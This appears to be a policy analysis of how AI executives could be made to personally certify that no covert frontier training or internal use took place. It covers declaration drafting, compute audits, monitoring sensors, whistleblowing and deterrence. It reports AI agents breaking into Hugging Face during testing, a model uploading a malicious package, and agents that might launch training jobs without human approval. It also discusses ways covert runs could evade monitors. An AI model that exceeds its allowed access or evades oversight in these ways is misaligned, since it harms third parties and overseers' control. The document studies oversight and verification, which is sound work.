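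The two sides disagreed more about what the framework meant than about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI wrote the framework and was the first to interpret it, and the good-faith exception protects a company whose reading is reasonable. An executive's signature would not have settled the dispute, because an executive who accepted OpenAI's reading could honestly have signed that the company complied. But an executive facing personal liability might have asked the lawyers to fix the wording before the release. This problem would be less likely if a regulator wrote the declaration and defined its terms.

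The second dispute is about what OpenAI told the public. In July 2026, hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

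If the complaint is right, OpenAI told officials who could compel answers more than it voluntarily told the public. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The two numbers may not be directly comparable, because a company may reasonably use a narrower definition in what it publishes. Still, the difference suggests that a formal legal demand can reveal internal activities that a company's public reports leave out.

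Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

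The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. California did not sue any executive, although the Unfair Competition Law it relies on applies to individuals as well as companies. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe about $265,000 between them. But courts sometimes count a violation for each person a company misled, and OpenAI has very many users, so the total could be far higher.

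### Can other laws reach the executive?

General laws against lying to the government fill some of the gap. New York makes it a crime to knowingly file a false document with a public office, punishable by up to four years in prison if the aim was to defraud the state. An employee who sends the Department of Financial Services a summary they know to be false could be guilty of this crime, even though the RAISE Act penalises only the company.

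Without a required signature, prosecutors first have to work out who lied. A safety team may draft the summary, lawyers may edit it, and an assistant may upload it. The chief executive may never have seen it. A signature would at least show who vouched for the document.

Investors can sue executives too. Pao and colleagues discuss Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors owned. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging, which became public only after California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's permit. Investors sued both companies and several executives. In March 2025 a federal court let important parts of the case continue, partly because the record Cruise had to give regulators did not match its public statements.

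The court also distinguished between two of the Cruise executives' descriptions of the cars. "Fully driverless" was too loose to support a legal claim, because investors would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. "Level 4 autonomy" has a technical definition, so the court could compare that description with the facts. A developer's claim to have "paused frontier development" resembles "fully driverless", while a claim to have trained nothing above 10^26 operations resembles "Level 4 autonomy".

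Cruise separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed in 2024 to pay $500,000. The agreement was with the company, as in the New York cybersecurity cases.

Some of the new laws may make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. Connecticut requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk, and California's SB 53 has a similar rule. If an engineer reports a secret training run this way, the chief executive should normally hear of it within three months. But in California, developers don't have to send the summary to an officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing, so the warning might not reach the person who ordered the run.

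### Has anyone proposed personal certification?

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they were following them, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, includes the ban on lying but not the certification. Even under Anthropic's proposal, each company would have certified its own compliance, and no named officer would have risked prison.

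California has adopted personal certification in data privacy. Under rules that the state's privacy regulator completed in 2025, many businesses must assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including training some automated systems. A senior executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business did these assessments and that the information it submits about them is correct. The first submissions are due in 2028. The executive does not have to guarantee that the business's systems are safe, whereas the safety determination in SB 1047 was much closer to such a guarantee.

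A legislature applying the Sarbanes-Oxley model to AI could start with the quarterly summaries on internal use, which California already requires and New York will soon. An officer could certify that the summary covered every frontier model the company had trained or was using. This would add little paperwork and would close the gap for models the company had never assessed. It would also address the objection that led to the removal of SB 1047's perjury clause better than a certificate of safety would, because the officer would not have to predict what a model might do.

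Publicly traded companies could do something similar without a new law. If a listed developer stated in a quarterly report that "we have trained no model above this limit since January", its officers' Sarbanes-Oxley certifications would cover the statement, as long as it mattered to investors. If the statement were false, the SEC could then bring a case against the officers personally. Developers that do not file such reports would need another way to have an executive personally vouch for the claim.

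## How would a declaration about training or deployment have to be worded, and who could sign it?

If a law or an agreement makes a named executive vouch for a company's restraint, someone has to write the text that the executive signs. The obvious first draft is one sentence:

> We have not trained a model above the limit.

A company could sign this declaration without provably lying, even if it had done most of what its rivals feared. Perjury law applies only to what a statement literally asserts, as Samuel Bronston's case showed, so the drafter has to anticipate evasions.

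### Improving the sentence clause by clause

"We" may mean only the company named on the letterhead, so a declaration that "we" have not trained a model could be true even if a sister company trained it, or a cloud provider trained it on its own chips and licensed it to the company. A clause meant to cover related companies can easily miss some of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its "affiliates", but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A safer clause covers direct and indirect control, anyone who trains a model at the company's request or with its money, and all computers, whoever owns them.

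In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish an audited account of their computing. They worry that work could drift to outside computers without anyone explicitly deceiving the public, so they recommend that companies expressly state that they have not moved work there.

The word "trained" is also ambiguous, because it covers several processes and a company can stop one while continuing the others. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. It may then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it had put off pretraining its next model until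 January. Anthropic could do any amount of further work on the models it already had without contradicting that announcement.

The FRONTIER Act bill handles this well by counting the operations used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then improves it 20 times, using 10^24 operations each time. No single run reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Counting this way also prevents a company from avoiding the limit by splitting one forbidden run into several smaller ones on the same model.

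The drafter still has to define what reinforcement learning includes. Much of its computing goes into the model's practice attempts, which look like ordinary use, and Dean and Larsen's scheme classes them as internal use. A company that kept its records this way could in good faith leave them out of its training total, so the declaration should state that the attempts count as training.

The declaration needs to state the first and last day of the period it covers, and the executive should sign only after the last day. "Trained" should also cover starting or continuing a run, because a run that is 40% complete on 30 June has not yet passed any limit. Similarly, the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

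Adding "or deployed" would not cover internal use. In the bill, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, other than one that mainly helps to develop or evaluate it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. Under the bill's definition, a developer that kept such models to itself could truthfully declare that it had deployed none of them. The declaration should therefore rule out all use except for listed exceptions, such as safety tests.

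The last addition is a duty to correct the declaration. Without it, an executive who signs honestly in July and learns in August about a secret training run in May has not lied and could keep quiet. A duty like the one in the export rules would make that silence an offence in itself.

With these changes, the declaration might read:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, neither the Company nor any Related Party trained a Covered Model, or used one for any purpose except the safety tests listed in Annex B. "Trained" includes starting or continuing any kind of training on anyone's computers. A Covered Model is one whose training has used, or was planned to use, more than 10^26 operations in total, counting pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (including the model's practice attempts) and any earlier training by someone else. A Related Party is anyone who directly or indirectly controls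 the Company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, and anyone who trains a model at its request, with its money or for its use. Annex A accounts for all the computing available to the Company and its Related Parties in this period. If I learn that any part of this declaration was wrong, I will tell the Authority in writing within five days.

The first sentence is still a plain claim about specific conduct, the kind of wording that worked best in the online oath experiment. But if the developer belongs to a large technology group, the definition of "Related Party" covers every data centre the group owns, and the developer's chief executive may know nothing about most of them. The parent company would probably have to sign its own declaration.

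### Where should the limit be?

This wording doesn't help much if the compute limit is set too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These included some that advanced the state of the art, and some took far less compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so counting every stage of training would not put these models over 10^26. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

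Anthropic could therefore have trained and used many of its 2026 models and still truthfully signed the declaration above. Increasingly capable models will probably fall below the declaration's computing threshold. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The FRONTIER Act bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

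Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that a draft bill using the lower threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A declaration that binds only companies already party to an agreement would largely avoid covering those start-ups.

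A lower limit is also harder to check. For the company with 100,000 chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations would take 28 million chip-hours, or just over 6% of its computing over six months. A run of 10^25 operations would take 2.8 million, or about 0.6%. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's account to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing, the error could hide nine runs at the lower limit but not quite one at the higher limit.

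Another option is to limit what the model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the discussion and published Anthropic's own figures, but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two developers' models could have the same loss but very different abilities.

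A company could also manipulate a model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so comply with the limit, and an executive could truthfully swear to its loss.

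It may be best for the declaration to use two tests, covering a model if it took more than 10^25 operations to train or if it scores above a set level on examinations run by an outside evaluator. The executive would then not have to judge whether a model is "too capable". But a company that hides a model will not submit it for examination, so the second test mainly catches efficient models that the company admits it has. For hidden models, the declaration still depends on the count of operations.

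### Could an executive sign for the waiting period?

The same drafting can cover a promise about internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Its central idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic will try a 14-day version first (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*).

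Anthropic's pledge begins when it finishes training a model "that advances the frontier of capabilities". For 14 days it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in the wording that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes. Anthropic wrote this as a public pledge and not as a sworn statement, and as a sworn statement it would have at least four weaknesses:

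1. The company decides which models advance the frontier. It could make ten small improvements in a row and consider none of them significant.
2. The wait starts after training, but developers save copies of a model throughout training. Researchers could use a nearly finished copy for weeks before the clock starts.
3. "Aimed at" refers to someone's purpose. An engineer might use the model to speed up safety tests and, in doing so, write code that also speeds up training.
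4. The new model could write training data during the wait, and an older model could then learn from it.

The third weakness is the hardest to fix. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work and that experts would mostly apply the same way. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that the simplest definition meeting their requirements would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research.

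For a wait of two or three months, the simplest definition may be good enough. The executive could sign this after the wait has ended:

> Training of Model M ended on 3 March 2027. From the day the Company saved the first copy of M until 2 May 2027, nobody at the Company or a Related Party used M, or anything M produced, for any purpose except the tests listed in Annex B.

This is stricter than what Amodei proposed, because it also stops staff from using the model for safety research unless the annex allows it. But the signer does not have to know why anyone used the model. A separate rule would have to define which models must wait, such as any that beat the company's last cleared model by a fixed margin on a named test.

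A company could easily keep the evidence. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log entry for each internal use of a model records which model was used and which research jobs it launched. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that outsiders need a verified account of computing even to check a delay in internal use, because otherwise the company could use the model on computers that nobody monitors. That account is necessary, but a hidden copy would use far too little computing to be noticed in it. In the example company, 64 chips running a secret copy for the whole 60 days would be 0.064% of the total. Records of who opened or copied the model's weights therefore probably matter more here.

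Even a true declaration would not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That reasoning doesn't depend on the forecast, which is speculative, though the exact figures do.

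### Who knows enough to sign?

The signer of an export end-use statement needs personal knowledge, authority and control. Probably nobody at an AI developer has all three. The chief executive has the authority, but knowledge of the facts is spread across several departments.

| Who | What they can know | What they could sign for the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Head of finance | What the company paid for chips, rented computing and electricity | This is all the computing we bought or rented |
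| Head of computing infrastructure | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | The log covers every hour of every chip |
| Heads of research | What each job was for and which model it changed | These are all the models my teams trained, with the total operations for each |
| Head of security | Who opened or copied a model's weights | Only the listed testers used this model |
| Senior lawyer | Which other companies and contractors are involved | These are all the Related Parties |

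These internal statements are sub-certifications, like those that division heads sign before executives sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. They are more useful if they can be checked against each other. The finance department's total should match the infrastructure department's log, and the number of operations that research heads report should match the hours in the log multiplied by chip speed. A research head would then need the infrastructure department's help to hide a run, and the finance department's help too if the run used rented chips.

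Suppose the example company has invoices for 438 million chip-hours and log entries for 425 million. The missing 13 million, 3% of the total, are less than half of what a run of 10^26 operations needs, so the chief executive has good reason to believe a denial at that limit. But they would be enough for four runs of 10^25 operations, so the chief executive could not confidently sign a denial at that lower limit based on the same records.

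Someone has to check that chips declared idle really were idle, perhaps from electricity records, with the same care as for busy chips. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's account, 7% of the computing is idle because of breakdowns, spare machines and racks that staff have not yet switched on. For the example company, that would be about 31 million chip-hours, more than a whole run at the higher limit.

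Both the chief executive and the head of computing infrastructure should sign. Only the chief executive can order every department to answer, and the head of computing infrastructure is the senior person closest to the logs. Dean and Larsen expect that a disclosure with real liability would make chief executives and boards do much more of their own checking to be sure they were not lying. They also list problems that would remain: executives who deceive, companies that follow only the letter of the rules, and conspiracies that the leadership does not know about.

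### Can an honest signer be wrong about the company's own systems?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a sworn statement could also be false when no employee is hiding anything. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, the victim, what OpenAI's own agents had done. During the attack, an OpenAI executive could have asked every department head whether the company's models had entered anyone else's systems, received honest answers, and in good faith signed a false statement that they had not.

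It was not an isolated event. Gangwar reports that an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California alleges dozens of incidents that OpenAI did not make public.

A secret training run would be much harder to overlook than a break-in, because agents could not use 28 million chip-hours without delaying other people's work and appearing in the log. Smaller jobs would be easier to miss. An agent with permission to run experiments might fine-tune a model, or ask a restricted model for help, without any person deciding that it should. If a model is already close to the limit, a few such jobs could push it over. Dean and Larsen's log would record which agent started each research job and which further jobs and agents that job started, so an investigator could trace them afterwards, provided the agents cannot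 change the log or run jobs outside it.

### "We did not" or "to my knowledge, we did not"?

After an incident like this, a careful lawyer would tell an executive not to sign an absolute denial. Adding "to my knowledge" makes the denial safer for the executive to sign but gives a rival less assurance. An executive who suspected nothing and asked nobody could sign it truthfully, and would not be wilfully blind.

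The company and the executive do not have to make the same statement. The company could state without qualification that no covered training took place, and owe a civil penalty if that turns out to be wrong for any reason. The executive could then swear to something narrower:

> I have read the statements in Annex C and questioned each person who signed one. The unexplained computing is no more than the amount shown in Annex A. After these inquiries, I believe the Company's declaration is true.

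The executive can be certain that the first of these sentences is true, and can check the second against the company's records. If agents had trained a model without anyone's knowledge, the company would pay, but the executive would have committed no crime. If the executive falsely claimed to have questioned the department heads, that lie alone could support a case, much as a false claim about controls can under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

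The form should also let a company report problems. New York's cybersecurity rule lets companies acknowledge a failure instead of certifying compliance, and an AI form could offer three options. The company could deny any covered training, admit a breach and describe it, or report that it cannot account for a stated amount of computing. An admission should give the dates of the run, the operations used, who has used the model since and where all the copies are. The third option is for honest companies with poor records. It also gives a rival useful information, because 2 million unexplained chip-hours are much less worrying than 40 million. Dean and Larsen similarly want each disclosure to list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, with an estimate of the error rate.

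A company might misuse the third option by reporting a large unexplained amount every quarter. The agreement could cap that amount below the size of a forbidden run and require an inspection of any company that exceeds the cap.

### How could anyone tell that the account is complete?

An inspector can confirm that every entry in Annex A is true without showing that nothing is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats completeness as a separate task, in which the verifier has to establish both that the company has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres and that it has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

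To account for hidden chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, because relatively few companies make advanced chips and a covert data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. The total in Annex A would then come from the manufacturers' sales records as well as from the signing company. Chips sold before the tracking began would remain a weak point.

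For known data centres, one option is to measure the chips' electricity use from outside. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would probably be difficult to distinguish training from other work by power consumption if the operator was trying to hide it. More encouragingly, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it trained a model, answered queries or sat idle. Software learned the patterns of permitted activity and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the software caught all 188 episodes, usually within seconds.

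The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip had its own monitor with the same error rate, a company with 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The approach also works better in data centres that only serve customers than in those where the company does some permitted training, because there the forbidden run would differ from the permitted ones mainly in size.

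Kimpson also tested defective versions of the operator's initial recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm during almost all idle time, so the omission was obvious. When the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and then raise no alarm for it. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, because relying on an operator's signature would bring back the problem the sensor was meant to solve.

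*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check a declaration. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors like Kimpson's. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner than the hardware methods, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

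The sub-certifications would give interviewers a list of names and a written claim from each person to ask about. However, all six methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They might reveal a forbidden training run, but they would probably miss a few dozen chips running a restricted model during its waiting period unless someone talked.

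## Would personal liability deter a covert training run or deployment?

An executive can still sign a false declaration, however carefully it is worded, if nobody is likely to find out. Under Becker's rule, they will do so if *G* > *p* × *c* × *L*. The running example used illustrative values of 30% for *p* (the chance of discovery), 50% for *c* (the chance of punishment after discovery) and $40 million for *L* (the loss if punished), so any gain *G* above $6 million was enough. For a secret training run, *p* is the hardest value to estimate, but a law or an agreement can probably change it the most.

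### How many people would have to keep quiet?

Suppose that everyone who knows about a forbidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

With 20 people this is about 18%, and with 100 people about 63%. A large run needs researchers, engineers who keep the chips working, and someone to pay for the electricity, so 100 people is plausible.

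The 1% could be far too high. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes studied three secrets that were eventually exposed, including mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). He estimated that each person involved had about a four-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the secret. At that rate, 100 people would together have a 0.04% chance of exposing a training run in a year. But Grimes assumed that the NSA's whole workforce knew the secret, which lowers his estimate.

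The assumption that each person decides independently whether to talk is a bigger problem. The organiser of a secret run can choose people who are loyal or believe in the project, and each of them may hope that someone else will speak up. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten nobody would ever talk, and that in the tenth each person has a 10% chance of talking. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance that someone exposes a given run is about 10% with 100 people and 9% with 20. Adding people barely raises the chance of exposure, which fits the long silence at Volkswagen.

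Fewer people may also be involved in future runs. If AI agents do most of the work and 20 people can manage a run that once took 100, even the optimistic formula gives 18% instead of 63%. Agents leave logs, but investigators can read them only if an investigation starts before the company deletes them.

Research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of *p*. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, which is close to the 30% in the running example. They estimated how many frauds usually stay hidden by studying former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen, who faced much closer scrutiny after it collapsed. Secret training runs may be harder to detect, because an accounting fraud usually leaves a shortage of cash that somebody eventually notices, while a training run leaves a better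 model, which the company could later attribute to clever research.

### Why would an employee speak up?

In an earlier study, published in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked at who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

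California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection but no reward. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

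An engineer who keeps the chips running might not be one of these employees. Even a safety researcher might not be protected if the secret run only broke a promise to rival companies, because breaking that promise does not necessarily endanger the public or violate the act.

Securities law is more generous to whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against investors. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the SEC. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, and in 2023 it paid one person nearly $279 million. These rewards also apply if a private company deceives its investors, but not if it deceives only a regulator or a competitor.

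### Does a sworn denial make reporting more likely?

Without a declaration, an engineer who reveals a secret run may be exposing nothing worse than a broken agreement. After an executive has signed a false declaration to a government body, the same engineer has evidence of a crime, and several general laws begin to help:

- California protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, whatever their job.
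- Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. An engineer could hand over the computing logs without losing a trade-secrets lawsuit.
- Anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence faces up to 10 years in prison. An executive who fired the engineer for talking to the FBI could be committing a second and more serious crime.

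A sworn declaration that may be false also gives prosecutors the possible crime they need before they can ask a grand jury to demand a company's emails and logs. Engineers often know a project only by its code name and may not realise that it breaks an agreement. If the company shows its staff the declaration, they can compare it with what they see at work.

Nobody has measured how much a declaration would increase reporting. If it doubled each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 2%, the chance of exposing a run that 50 people knew about would rise from 39% to 64%, assuming they decided independently. But in the less optimistic example, where people talk in only one project out of ten, doubling each person's chance of reporting in that project would leave the overall chance of exposure at about 10%. In that case, a declaration would help only if it made people willing to talk in projects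 where nobody would have talked otherwise.

Recent events at OpenAI may have had the opposite effect. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company dismissed three safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was auditing the incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct involving confidential information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

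The three dismissed employees wrote in an open letter that their dismissal had made current employees "afraid to speak". Outsiders cannot tell whose account of the dismissals is right. But an engineer thinking about reporting a secret run may be deterred simply because people who worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs, whatever the reason.

Requiring staff to sign sub-certifications could also discourage them from reporting a covert run, because an engineer who has signed a false one may have to confess to a crime. Leniency for those who come forward, as in cartel cases, would help, though perhaps it should not extend to anyone who ordered the run.

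### Would evaluators inside the company notice?

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

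METR has also studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including the computing used for training. Someone reviewing those figures could notice a large unexplained training run, but METR was not looking for one, and a company that wanted to hide a run could leave it out of the data.

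Readers could not check much of METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. A committee of British MPs asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy.

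Confidentiality would be less of a problem for a declaration that a developer has not trained or deployed a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too sensitive to publish. But an evaluator could keep those figures confidential and still publish that it found no unexplained computing large enough for a forbidden run, which is all a rival needs to know.

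OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company named four outside assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months, with access to selected material |
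| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may come and decides whether to grant their requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

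None of the four is looking for undeclared models. An assessor studying one training run would not normally come across another that the company never mentioned. If Transluce happened to find a secret internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not publish its results. If an executive had sworn to the government that the model did not exist, Transluce's staff could probably still report it to prosecutors, since courts rarely enforce contracts that would stop someone from reporting a crime.

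One of Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI already works a little like a declaration. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limited its work. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that no other run of this size took place, and Apollo cannot establish this independently. OpenAI would have to attest to it, or Apollo could report that OpenAI refused. However, Apollo is not a government body, so the false-statement offence would probably not apply.

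Gyges argues that METR cannot be a serious check on Anthropic because its staff are too few and have close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes. The last objection seems the strongest, since a company planning a secret run could first find a reason to end the arrangement. But an abrupt end would alarm rivals. A declaration could also state that the company had not reduced any evaluator's access during the period it covers.

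Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that talk of "verifying" commitments is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that someone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This objection is much weaker for a statement about how many operations a company has used, because evaluators could compare that statement with the records.

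If evaluators had a 50% chance of noticing a forbidden run and employees had an independent 30% chance of exposing it, the total chance of discovery would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. That would more than double *p*. This calculation depends on evaluators being able to see all of the company's computing, which they apparently cannot do at OpenAI.

### Do executives respond to personal penalties?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 review of research on corporate crime by the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which pools the results of studies on social policy. They found little consistent evidence that new laws or punishments, used alone, deter companies or their managers. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties, worked more reliably. Many of the studies were weak, and they dealt mostly with matters such as pollution and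 workplace safety, not sworn lies. Still, the result suggests that a law relying only on long prison sentences for false declarations would deter less than hoped.

Punishment may also deter only some people. In a 1996 experiment, Raymond Paternoster and Simpson asked MBA students how likely they would be to commit various corporate crimes. The threat of punishment influenced students with weaker moral objections, but made little difference to those who thought the act was seriously wrong, since they would not do it anyway. However, the students were answering questions about imaginary situations.

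A better test of real behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England. Several states changed their marriage laws so that a husband's creditors could no longer take his wife's property. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less to lose if their bank failed. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks run by these men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. So managers seem to be more careful when their own money is at stake, at least when they are likely to lose it if the business fails, without anyone having to prove a crime.

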